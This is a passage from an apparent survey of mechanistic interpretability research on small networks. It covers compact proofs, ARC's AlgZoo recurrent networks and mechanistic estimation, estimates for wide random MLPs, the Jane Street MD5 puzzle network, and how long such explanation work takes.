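Gross and colleagues' transformers had no MLP. Yip and colleagues applied the method to the MLP in networks that do modular addition, where each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. The computation their program needs grows only with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers. In the networks where the explanation fits well, the median limit on one main part of the error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive calculation. These limits apply to the MLP's output, not to the accuracy of the whole network. They are loose because Yip and colleagues could not efficiently take into account that overestimates in one part of the curve cancel underestimates in another.

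The group networks and the networks that find the largest number have useful bounds on their overall accuracy, but they have only thousands or tens of thousands of weights. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tried the approach on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. It obtained informative bounds within single MLP layers, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous.

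Previous proofs had to be written by hand for each task, and this work aims to remove that bottleneck. It uses a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe a model's activations in all layers with one shared list of features. The proof first assumes that this description is perfect and then limits how wrong it can be. If εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + (new error in layer l)

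where Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer could magnify errors tenfold, an error at the start could be 10,000 times as large after four layers.

New errors arise partly because several features affect the same neuron. If two features contribute 1 and −1 to a ReLU neuron, considering them separately gives ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1, but the neuron's actual output is ReLU(0) = 0. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for an average of 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Penalising the other contributions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in the description's quality. This makes it easier to prove things about each layer, but not enough to give a useful bound for the whole model.

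Some researchers instead prove narrower claims, none of which bounds a language model's overall performance. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify statements about attention that hold for small changes to a single input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits that provably match the network's behaviour over a continuous range of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on a stated set of inputs, and in some cases installs such a program in the network.

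### Does a worst-case proof ask too much?

Random sampling is enough for someone who only wants to know a network's accuracy. Testing a K = 20 network on a few thousand random lists would give its accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point. Filan raised this point with Gross, who gave two reasons for preferring proofs.

A proof covers rare inputs that a sample would probably miss, which matters if a model might occasionally do something disastrous. A bound on average accuracy is not much help here, since a model with 95% accuracy can still fail often. But these proofs divide the inputs into cases, so a researcher can give the dangerous cases more weight, although the bound may then be much worse.

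The second reason, which has become Gross's main interest, is that proofs are a hard-to-game way of grading explanations. An "explanation" that consists of the entire network gets a perfect score from causal scrubbing but no credit from a compact proof, because it saves no computation. Similarly, "it finds the maximum" perfectly describes what a perfect network does, but doesn't help prove that a particular set of weights does so.

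Gross nevertheless does not expect compact proofs for deployed language models as they are now. The bounds would be vacuous unless the proof did little more than run the model on every input and merge near-duplicates. Gross sees no fundamental obstacle if developers are willing to change a model to make proofs easier, but expects this to be so difficult and costly that it makes sense only where the stakes are extremely high.

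The alternative is to give up the guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of bounding the worst case, as in the "heuristic arguments" developed at ARC, which funded their project. A heuristic argument treats unexplained errors as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For the 100 errors of size 0.01, it would predict a total near zero, give or take 0.1, instead of allowing for a total of 1. Gross would keep proofs for the parts of a network that have a clear structure and use sampling or heuristic arguments for the rest. The estimate could be far more accurate than a worst-case bound, but it could also be too high if the errors happen to push in the same direction. ARC accepts this risk in its mechanistic estimates.

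## Predicting accuracy from the weights: recurrent networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

A mechanistic estimate, unlike the bound in a compact proof, comes with no guarantee, so researchers need another way to tell a good estimate from a bad one. ARC described two ways to do this when it released AlgZoo in January 2026, and used them to judge its own work on three small recurrent networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). ARC believes that it fully understands the 10-parameter network and more or less understands the 32-parameter one. It has put substantial effort into the 432-parameter network but has not managed to explain it.

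### The networks and their task

Each network reads a list of n numbers, one at a time, and has to give the position of the second largest. ARC tests the networks on numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A network with d hidden neurons computes

h(0) = 0
h(t+1) = ReLU(W·h(t) + V·x(t)), for t = 0, 1, …, n − 1
logits = U·h(n)

The networks have no biases. V holds one weight for each neuron, W one for each ordered pair of neurons, and U one for each combination of neuron and list position. The total is d + d² + nd parameters.

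| Neurons (d) | List length (n) | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-written network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

The last column gives the accuracy of networks that ARC wrote by hand for the same tasks, using what it had learned from the trained ones.

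### Two ways to score an estimate

Sampling is inductive because it assumes that untested inputs behave like the sampled ones, whereas a mechanistic estimate has to be deduced from the network's structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that outputs either 0 or 1. Suppose a rough argument from the structure predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs. Sampling then gives an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should count those hundred inputs as ones and keep the prediction of 0 for all the others until it has an explanation that covers them too.

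ARC's more practical score is an estimate's squared error for a given amount of computation, compared with that of sampling. The 432-parameter network needs 2,880 multiplications to process one list. Running it on 10,000 random lists therefore takes about 29 million multiplications, and the resulting estimate of its accuracy is typically off by 0.21 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computation has to come at least as close on average over many similar networks, since a single estimate may be close by luck.

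The other score is surprise accounting, which Hilton, a researcher at ARC, introduced in June 2024. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. An explanation adds bits to the total whenever it relies on a fact about the weights that could have been otherwise. The total also includes any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains once the explanation is known.

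ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to choose the weights. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, takes 10 bits of optimisation. If the total surprise is no greater than the optimisation, ARC regards the network as fully understood. Nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation a training run applies, but the number cannot exceed the bits needed to store the weights.

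### Ten parameters

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is the smaller one. Let Δ be the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

ARC first rescaled the two hidden neurons so that their input weights became +1 and −1, which doesn't change the network's output. It then looked at the signs and rough sizes of the other weights. Each neuron reduces its own next value, with a weight between −1 and 0, and increases the other neuron's, with a weight of at least 1.

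This is enough to work out the form of Δ. Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first step, the first neuron holds x₀ and the second holds 0. After the second step, they hold

ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀) and ReLU(q·x₀ − x₁)

where p is at most 1 and q is at least 1. If x₁ is well below x₀, only the second neuron is active, and Δ is positive whatever the exact weights are. If x₁ is well above x₀, only the first neuron is active, and Δ is negative. When the two numbers are close, both neurons are active and pull Δ in opposite directions, so the answer depends on how well their weights balance. A negative x₀ leads to three more cases of the same kind.

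The plane of possible inputs thus has six regions, separated by rays from the origin. Within each region, Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for two positive coefficients. In the two regions that contain the line x₀ = x₁, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer therefore deviates from the correct line by an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. The standard normal distribution favours no direction, so the error rate is the share of a full turn that lies between the two lines:

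(2/4,096) / 2π = 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This estimate is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Computing it took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists for similar precision.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four entries of W is larger or smaller than 1 in size: 14 bits.
- Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions: 4 bits.
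- The near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle regions, at 11 bits each: 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits. Rescaling the neurons adds no bits because the rescaling works for any weights, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC considers it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, since training probably had to balance the coefficients in the middle regions. This comparison is the weakest part of the argument because ARC did not measure the optimisation.

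The analysis also shows how to write a perfect network by hand. Give the two neurons input weights of +1 and −1, let each neuron affect itself with weight −1 and the other with weight +1, and let each position's logit be one neuron minus the other. On the inputs (3, 1), the network runs like this:

1. It reads 3. The neurons receive 3 and −3, and the ReLU turns these into 3 and 0.
2. It reads 1. The first neuron receives −3 + 0 + 1 = −2 and the second receives 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. The ReLU turns these into 0 and 2.
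3. The logit for the first position is 0 − 2 = −2, and the logit for the second is −0 + 2 = 2. The network picks the second position, which holds the smaller number.

For any two inputs, the neurons end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), like the hidden neurons of the XOR network that measures a distance. Δ is then exactly 2(x₀ − x₁), which always has the right sign.

### Thirty-two parameters

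Going through every region worked because there were only six. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and checking each one takes computation and adds surprise. Sixteen neurons that are each on or off at ten steps allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, although far fewer can occur. The 432 weights take up 13,824 bits when stored at 32 bits each. At even one bit per region, an explanation that covered more than 13,824 regions would use more bits than a plain list of the weights. ARC would not count that as understanding, and sampling would also take much less computation.

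ARC didn't consider brute force adequate even for the network with four neurons and lists of three numbers. It reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves the computation the same, so one calculation can cover several cases. The hand-written two-neuron network has an exact symmetry, because reversing the signs of both inputs and exchanging the two neurons gives the same computation with the answer reversed. Analyzing lists that begin with a positive number therefore also covers lists that begin with a negative one. A trained network has such symmetries only approximately, so using each one saves computation but adds some error.

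ARC estimated the 98.5% accuracy in two ways, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. To measure the method's general accuracy, ARC added noise to the network's weights many times and averaged the squared error over the noisy versions. The method roughly matched sampling. It is less clear whether the explanation also counts as full understanding in terms of surprise, and ARC says only that it "more-or-less" does.

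### The network with 432 parameters

With 16 neurons and ten steps, ARC looked for neurons that compute something recognisable. After rescaling, it found five that receive almost nothing from the other eleven. Write n₁, n₂, n₄, n₆ and n₇ for their activations, using ARC's numbering. When the network reads a number x, it updates them approximately as follows, with the previous step's values on the right:

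n₂ ← n₂ + n₄
n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)
n₆ ← ReLU(n₂ − x)
n₇ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)
n₁ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

Here are the activations as the network reads the list 2, 5, 3, 1:

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the current one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the current number exceeds it. Their sum is the running maximum, which is 2 after the first number and 5 from then on. If all the numbers so far are negative, the running maximum stays at 0.

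The other three neurons each hold a maximum minus the current number. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of everything so far, so it ends at 5 − 1 = 4. Neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the current one, which is the 3 at the end of the list. The maximum is still 5, so neuron 6 also ends at 4. Neuron 1 leaves out the number two places back, which is the 5. The largest remaining number is 3, so neuron 1 ends at 3 − 1 = 2.

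ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima. They are useful for this task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case the maximum drops to the second-largest. ARC extended the idea into a hand-written network with 22 neurons, which computes the leave-one-out maximum for each of the ten positions and gets 99% of lists right.

This doesn't explain the trained network, which has 16 neurons and is 95.3% accurate. Most of its other eleven neurons have many strong connections, so a few large weights aren't enough to identify their roles. ARC also could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-written network, so the trained network may find the position of the second-largest number differently.

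Another problem is that the explanation uses weights of 1, −1 and 0, which only approximate the real ones. ARC did not work out the effect of the differences. If one weight were 0.98 instead of 1, for example, a stored maximum could shrink by 17% over nine steps. The errors matter more in neurons like neuron 1, whose input combines the values of several others. An estimate of the accuracy has to include these effects, since they may cause the network's mistakes.

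### Attempts on the open challenge

ARC invited other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate for the 432-parameter network that matches sampling with the same amount of computation. Entrants can use the noise test that ARC used for the 32-parameter network, and ARC also released five networks of the same design trained from other random seeds. ARC would regard success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks as a major research breakthrough. It expects a solution to combine features such as the leave-one-out maxima with the symmetry-based case analysis, and to be carried out mostly by an algorithm.

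Two people posted partial explanations in the forum replies. One found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 hold weighted sums of the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The weights in these sums depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This formula explained 99.2% of the variance in those neurons' activations, but the person who found it could only partly explain how the network's weights produce it, and had not worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

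The other, Keane, simplified the inputs by setting every number except the two largest to zero. This raised the accuracy to 100%, so the network's mistakes seem to come from interference by the smaller numbers. Almost every ablation reduced accuracy sharply, so an explanation could ignore few neurons. On these simplified lists, the hidden state moves along a spiral after a large number arrives, and the output weights convert its position on the spiral into a position in the list. A smaller shift in the hidden state indicates which of the two large numbers came first.

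Someone replied that Keane seemed to be getting close to a mechanistic estimate, but would need to deduce such patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. This pattern determines whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero, so all the later steps combine into a single table of weights. There are 90 tables, one for each ordered pair of positions of the two largest numbers, and they turned out to be simple. When the largest number comes before the second largest, three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variance in the logits, and when it comes after, one direction accounts for 87% to 93%.

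However, Keane's simplified lists leave out what makes the task hard. The network makes no mistakes on them, so studying them alone can't explain why its accuracy on ordinary lists is 95.3%. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete solution, with or without AI agents.

### Estimates for wide random networks

ARC describes its work on AlgZoo mainly as a warm-up. It is looking for an algorithm that can produce mechanistic estimates for any network, and doesn't plan to explain networks one neuron at a time. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network design has an estimation procedure that, given the weights and an explanation of them, has a mean squared error no larger than sampling's for the same amount of computation. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights.

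The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. *Competing with sampling* closes it by requiring one explanation to work for a range of randomly drawn questions about the network. The principle is still not fully formal, because "mechanistic" has no exact definition.

In May 2026, ARC showed how to estimate the average output of MLPs with many neurons in each layer and random, untrained weights more efficiently than by sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over standard normal inputs, without running the network on any input.

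For example, suppose a single neuron computes ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂). The weighted sum z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by 0.006.

The next layer is harder because its inputs are no longer normally distributed. The method, cumulant propagation, describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from normally distributed. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a chosen order K. The first-order cumulants of the output are the estimate. A higher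 K gives a more accurate result, but each extra order multiplies the running time by roughly the number of neurons in a layer.

For a fixed number of layers of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best algorithm is faster by a factor of n, taking time proportional to n/ε², when ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and gives no guarantee for any particular width, so they also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It outperformed sampling at computational budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error.

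The advantage is larger for rare events. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, points out that N samples provide almost no information about events with a probability well below 1/N. With about as much computation as N samples require, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N to within 30%.

The method works less well on deep networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. In their main experiment L/n is 1/64, so each extra order should reduce the error considerably. With 32 layers of the same width, L/n is 1/8 and each extra order helps much less.

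A public contest has tested the 32-layer case. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of the outputs of random MLPs. One contestant, jamesrahenry, reports in *predicting a network without running* that formulas alone did not work well enough in the first phase and that carefully designed sampling remained the best approach. This conclusion may not cover the strongest entries, because many high-scoring methods were not published. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, mentions a contestant who checked 1,405 submissions and found that 864 had scored better than the contestant's own, nearly all of them undocumented.

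### Why trained networks are harder

Hilton compares ARC's programme to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be to keep an estimate accurate as training changes the weights, and Hilton expects this to be much more difficult. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest with ARC, says the ultimate goal is to find methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

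Cumulant propagation has to ignore cumulants above some order. These are small enough to ignore in a wide random network, but training can make them large. According to *Competing with sampling*, the method will therefore probably not work even for a network with one hidden layer and only its output weights trained. In 2025, ARC had a partial solution for that case, which must be given extra information about the trained weights.

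Recurrent networks pose a separate difficulty, even with random weights, because they use the same weights at every step. An accidental pattern in W acts again at each step and can build up into structure that would be extremely unlikely in a random MLP, where each layer's weights are independent of the previous layer's. ARC thinks a method for random recurrent networks might be a large part of a method for all networks.

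The 432-parameter network is trained and recurrent. It is only 16 neurons wide and runs for ten steps, whereas the May 2026 result depends on layers being much wider than the network is deep. Training set neuron 4's weights from neurons 2 and 4 close to −1, so it subtracts the running maximum from each new number. Random weights would almost never line up this way.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to build the explanation during training instead of searching for it afterwards. A second algorithm would run alongside training and record the structure that each change to the weights creates, using no more compute than the training itself. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) presents the aim as a technology that could describe the algorithms inside a model while it is being trained. ARC has not yet shown that this works on a trained network as complicated as those in AlgZoo.

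ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, by at least a small margin, but this conjecture has since failed. With sampling, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of samples N grows, so the sum of the errors over all N is infinite. A mechanistic estimator was conjectured to always be able to make the corresponding sum finite. This would have given ARC a purely formal test to replace the undefined word "mechanistic", and AI systems are much better at searching for something that meets a formal test.

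In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof-checking language Lean. The speed-up is possible for some problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfies a random logical formula, but not for all. The formal test would also have been flawed because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their samples evenly instead of drawing them at random, often pass it without being mechanistic. The counterexample doesn't affect the weaker claim that mechanistic estimates can match sampling, and Hilton and colleagues regard it as only a small setback for ARC's overall agenda.

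### Accurate estimates and human understanding

One objection to ARC's standard is that it measures something other than understanding. A person who has followed the trace of 2, 5, 3, 1 knows something true and useful about the 432-parameter network, but that knowledge earns no credit until somebody uses it to produce a good estimate of the accuracy. An algorithm's estimate could get full credit even if nobody could say what method the network uses.

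ARC accepts this consequence and, in *Competing with sampling*, explicitly aims for "a non-human understanding", arguing that most networks are probably too complex for a person to understand fully. The explanation of a network might be as long as the network and just as hard to read, because an algorithm would use it, not a person. ARC therefore hesitates to call its work "interpretability", although the summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

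ARC wants such estimates mainly to find out how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and detecting it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Anyone who knows the conditions are independent can instead estimate each probability with about a million samples and multiply the results. This works whether a person or an algorithm discovers the independence, but the difference matters to someone who wants to learn the network's method, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. They could not have learned from an accuracy figure alone that the network was rotating points around a circle.

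## How long the work takes and what the time is spent on

ARC has not published how many hours it spent on the 432-parameter network, and few write-ups of small-network projects report how long the work took. The available figures come mostly from challenges and blog posts. They over-represent successes, since people who give up on a network seldom write about it.

### A hand-written network with 2,721 layers

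The most detailed log of a single attempt covers a network that Jane Street, a trading firm, wrote by hand instead of training it. The firm released the network as a puzzle, with its weights. The network takes a short text as input and outputs 0 for almost all texts. On the puzzle page, Jane Street gave "vegetable dog" as a sample input, suggested starting with the last two layers, and asked readers to report what they worked out.

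The puzzle dates from February 2025. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a later solver's write-up, gives the date as February 2026, but Jane Street's account of the solution, which was already circulating by then, dates the puzzle to the previous year. The write-up reports 2,721 linear layers in a 1.1 GB file. At four bytes per weight, the file holds about 275 million weights.

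Jane Street's account follows Alex, a university student whose roommate had given up on the puzzle after two nights. Alex plotted the last layers and saw that every weight was a whole number, which training would not have produced. The final layer had 48 weights in three groups of sixteen, with the values 1, −2 and 1. The layer before it held three slightly shifted copies of the same sixteen numbers. For each number v and a stored target x, the two layers together compute

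ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

With a target of 199, the formula works out as follows:

| v | ReLU(v − 200) | ReLU(v − 199) | ReLU(v − 198) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 199 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 205 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

If v is below the target x, all three terms are zero. If v exceeds x by d, the total is (d − 1) − 2d + (d + 1) = 0. So for whole numbers, the result is 1 only when v equals x. The final layer adds sixteen such results and subtracts 15, so the network outputs 1 only if all sixteen numbers match their targets. Alex could read the targets from the biases, but he still needed a text that would make the earlier layers produce them. Gradient ascent could not find one, because small changes to an ordinary input leave the output at 0.

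Alex spent hours tracing parts of the network by hand, then tried using a solver. Alex converted the network into an integer linear program, a list of linear conditions that a solver tries to satisfy with whole numbers. A ReLU outputs 0 if its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. This is not linear, but linear conditions can express it with an extra whole-number variable that records whether the input is negative. The solver ran for a long time without finishing.

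So Alex shrank the program. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the nodes only copied a value, so he merged any node that had a single input with weight 1 into that input. If all of a node's incoming weights were positive, the value reaching its ReLU was never negative and the ReLU had no effect, so he could pass the node's inputs straight to the next layer. He also merged nodes with identical inputs. Repeating these steps cut the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish.

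He then worked out the range of values each node could take, one layer at a time, and found that many could only be 0 or 1. That made it practical to switch to a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The problem needed one variable for each possible value of each node, or 200,000 in total. After a day, the solver had reduced them to 20,000 but was no longer making progress.

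Alex made progress by thinking about the puzzle's designer, who had built a function that search could not run backwards. The standard examples of such functions are hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The layer widths repeated the same pattern 32 times. Alex asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and nearly all of them seemed to fit, so the pattern suggested a hash function but not which one. (Another solver counted 64 repeated sections, which is the number of steps in the hash function MD5.) Alex then fed strings into the network and compared its second-to-last layer with the hashes that ordinary software gave for the same strings. Of the common hash functions, only MD5 matched.

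Alex then spent two days on an approach that failed. The network computed the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters, and he suspected that this bug would let him reverse the hash. He had Gemini write an MD5 program, matched every neuron to a variable in it, and traced the bug to the first seven layers, which store the length of the text in bits. For example, a text of 48 characters has 384 bits. MD5 stores this as the bytes 128 and 1, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network put all 384 in the first byte. Alex could now write down a version of MD5 with the same bug, but it looked no easier to reverse. When he reported the bug to Jane Street, he learned that it was an accident.

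The designer intended the last step to be guessing the text, which was two lower-case English words separated by a space, like "vegetable dog". Alex had already tried a word search, but his list of the 10,000 most common words was too short. A longer list produced the answer, "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton.

Jane Street says only that Alex spent "many days" on the problem before he thought of hash functions, and gives no total. The solver who counted 64 sections took about a week, including about five days trying to reverse an irreversible function. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reports a running time of 1.2 seconds, but that is the time needed to check the answer, because the first phrase its program tries is the right one. It also states that nobody needed to explain the other 2,719 layers, which is true once somebody has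 recognised MD5.

### Recorded times and impressions

The best-documented times are for Casper's two challenges. Heimersheim (StefanHex) reports that each took "two somewhat experienced researchers" about 24 working hours, but does not make clear whether this is their combined time. He spent a couple more days on interventions, causal scrubbing and the write-up. The hours for the transformer include time the pair spent on several unsuccessful methods, such as studying attention patterns and ablating MLP neurons, before they noticed the structure in the embeddings.

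Another researcher spent much longer on the same transformer. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2*, which argues that the network does have a coherent method, took roughly one month of focused work on a research grant, after an earlier attempt of a few days made no progress. As a check, the researcher set the weights of a similar transformer by hand to follow the proposed method, and it reproduced Casper's labels perfectly. This proves that a transformer can work that way, but not that the trained one does, and the researcher was not certain that the explanation was even partially correct.

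Nanda got the core results on Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, in about 20 hours over two and a half days. Roughly four of those hours were spent making charts. Nanda was investigating a narrow question, how the network represents the board, and found that it tracks whether each piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Nanda thought the speed was partly due to luck.

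For other projects, only upper limits or impressions of the time spent are available. In *Interlude*, a blog post announcing the first results on modular addition, Nanda mentions leaving a job a few months earlier and taking some time off since. The work behind those results therefore took a few months at most. It did not explain how the ReLU neurons contribute to the computation, which Yip and colleagues explained in 2024. Casper writes that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn spent "quite a bit of effort" and that several other people got stuck, but gives no hours for anyone.

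Deadlines also limit how long the work can take. Bau Lab, an academic research group, runs *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series of monthly challenges to reverse engineer a small trained network. The first, *Max of List* (2026), closed on 30 April, which caps entrants' calendar time but does not indicate how many hours they worked. The second, *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), uses a transformer with 9,600 parameters. A published solution, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, does not state how long it took.

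The table lists these cases in order of size. The approximate counts for Casper's networks and the modular addition network follow from the sizes of their layers.

| Network | Parameters | Standard of explanation | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's second-largest-number network | 432 | Predicting performance from the weights | Not recorded | Unsolved |
| Bau Lab's symbol counter | 9,600 | Tracing the mechanism | Not recorded | Solved |
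| Casper's digit classifier | Over 80,000 | Tracing the mechanism, last layers only | 24 hours, plus testing | Solved |
| Modular addition | About 225,000 | Tracing the mechanism | A few months at most | Solved except for the ReLU step |
| Casper's transformer, first solution | About 350,000 | Tracing the mechanism | 24 hours, plus testing | Accepted, but no labelling rule |
| Casper's transformer, second solution | About 350,000 | Tracing the mechanism, down to single neurons | About a month | Rival explanation, unconfirmed |
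| Othello-GPT | Millions | How it represents the board | 20 hours | Core result found |
| Jane Street's network | About 275 million | Naming the rule | About a week for one solver | Solved |

Parameter count alone is not a reliable guide to effort. Nobody has solved the smallest network, the largest took one person about a week, and Casper's transformer took either 24 hours or a month. These few cases can't establish what does predict effort, because the people had different amounts of experience and some had hints.

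Size matters when the task, the design and the standard stay the same, since ARC understood its networks less well at each step from 10 parameters to 32 to 432. The largest network in ARC's collection has 1,408 parameters.

### What makes a network hard to explain

Recognising the method helps enormously. Alex ran solvers for days without getting near an answer, then identified MD5 after correctly guessing what kind of function he was facing. Grigsby and colleagues write that in the earlier work on modular addition and permutations, the solution was already well known, and the researchers supplied evidence that the network had learned it. This slightly understates what that work involved, because the two teams that studied permutations knew the relevant mathematics and still reached conflicting explanations. Knowing the mathematics makes it quicker to form a hypothesis, but testing it can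 take just as long.

Grigsby and colleagues worked on a less familiar problem. They studied the symmetries of a plane tiled with equilateral triangles, which form an infinite Coxeter group. Each symmetry can be written as a string of the letters a₁, a₂ and a₃, which stand for three reflections. Different strings can describe the same symmetry, as a₁a₂a₁ and a₂a₁a₂ do. They trained a one-layer transformer with about 800,000 parameters to report which letters can come last in a shortest string for a given symmetry and, in a second task, which can come first. It was almost always right on strings in a standard form.

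In the last-letter task, the network's attention distinguished between odd and even positions, which led the researchers to a rule they proved by hand. The last letter of a shortest string always qualifies. The next-to-last letter qualifies exactly when some letter an even number of places from the end reappears two places later. In a₁a₂a₁, the first letter reappears in third place, so a₂ can also come last, as it does in a₂a₁a₂. In a₁a₂a₃, the first letter does not reappear, so only a₃ can come last. In the first-letter task, attention concentrated at the start of the string, and the researchers proved that the first six letters of the standard form determine the answer.

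Looking at the network prompted these findings, but they are facts about the group. Grigsby and colleagues left for future work the question of how the network computes its answers, although mathematicians already have an algorithm for such groups that could serve as a hypothesis. The paper does not include how long the work took.

Regular weights also save a lot of effort. Alex could remove 96% of the nodes in his program without changing the output, because a copying weight was exactly 1. In a trained network such weights are only approximately 1, so each node removed this way would add an error.

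Trained networks can be irregular in a more basic way, as Bau Lab's symbol counter demonstrates. It reads ten symbols, each a letter from a to j, and reports how many different letters occur. The task treats all ten letters alike, so a programmer would write one test and apply it to each letter. According to *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, the trained network divides the letters among four mechanisms, each with its own attention head in the second layer:

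- **b:** The head attends to b if it occurs, and otherwise to a marker at the start of the input. The difference between the two adds one to the count.
- **f:** Another head does the same for f, but falls back on g, d or h.
- **a, d, g and h:** Each of the four heads in the first layer copies one of these letters into later positions. The second-layer head reads the accumulated record near the end of the input.
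- **c, e, i and j:** The start marker pushes the answer towards low counts. Each of these letters weakens the head's attention to the marker, which raises the count by about one.

Ablating one of these heads made every count wrong when the input contained that head's letters, but caused no errors otherwise. The network has only 9,600 parameters and made no mistakes on the test inputs, but explaining it required finding four separate mechanisms.

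Depth adds work because later layers operate on the output of earlier ones. Bau Lab calls the one-layer version of its April puzzle, which uses single-digit numbers, the easier one. In the two-layer version, the network receives numbers up to 99 as separate digits and has to combine the digits before it can compare anything. But depth adds much less work when the layers repeat. MD5 relies on addition modulo 2³², and a single addition takes about 20 layers of Jane Street's network. Because the same blocks recur throughout and Alex had an MD5 program to compare them with, he could match every neuron to a variable and find the bug in two days. By comparison, the second explanation of Casper's one-layer transformer took a month.

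When the work can stop depends on how strict the standard of explanation is. The Jane Street puzzle only required solvers to name the rule, and the two days Alex spent tracing the mechanism did not help him solve it. At the strictest standard, researchers have not yet managed to explain models with even a few hundred parameters. This may be partly because few people have tried. ARC thinks researchers with ambitious goals have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partially understanding enormously complex ones.

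## What AI agents can do of the work

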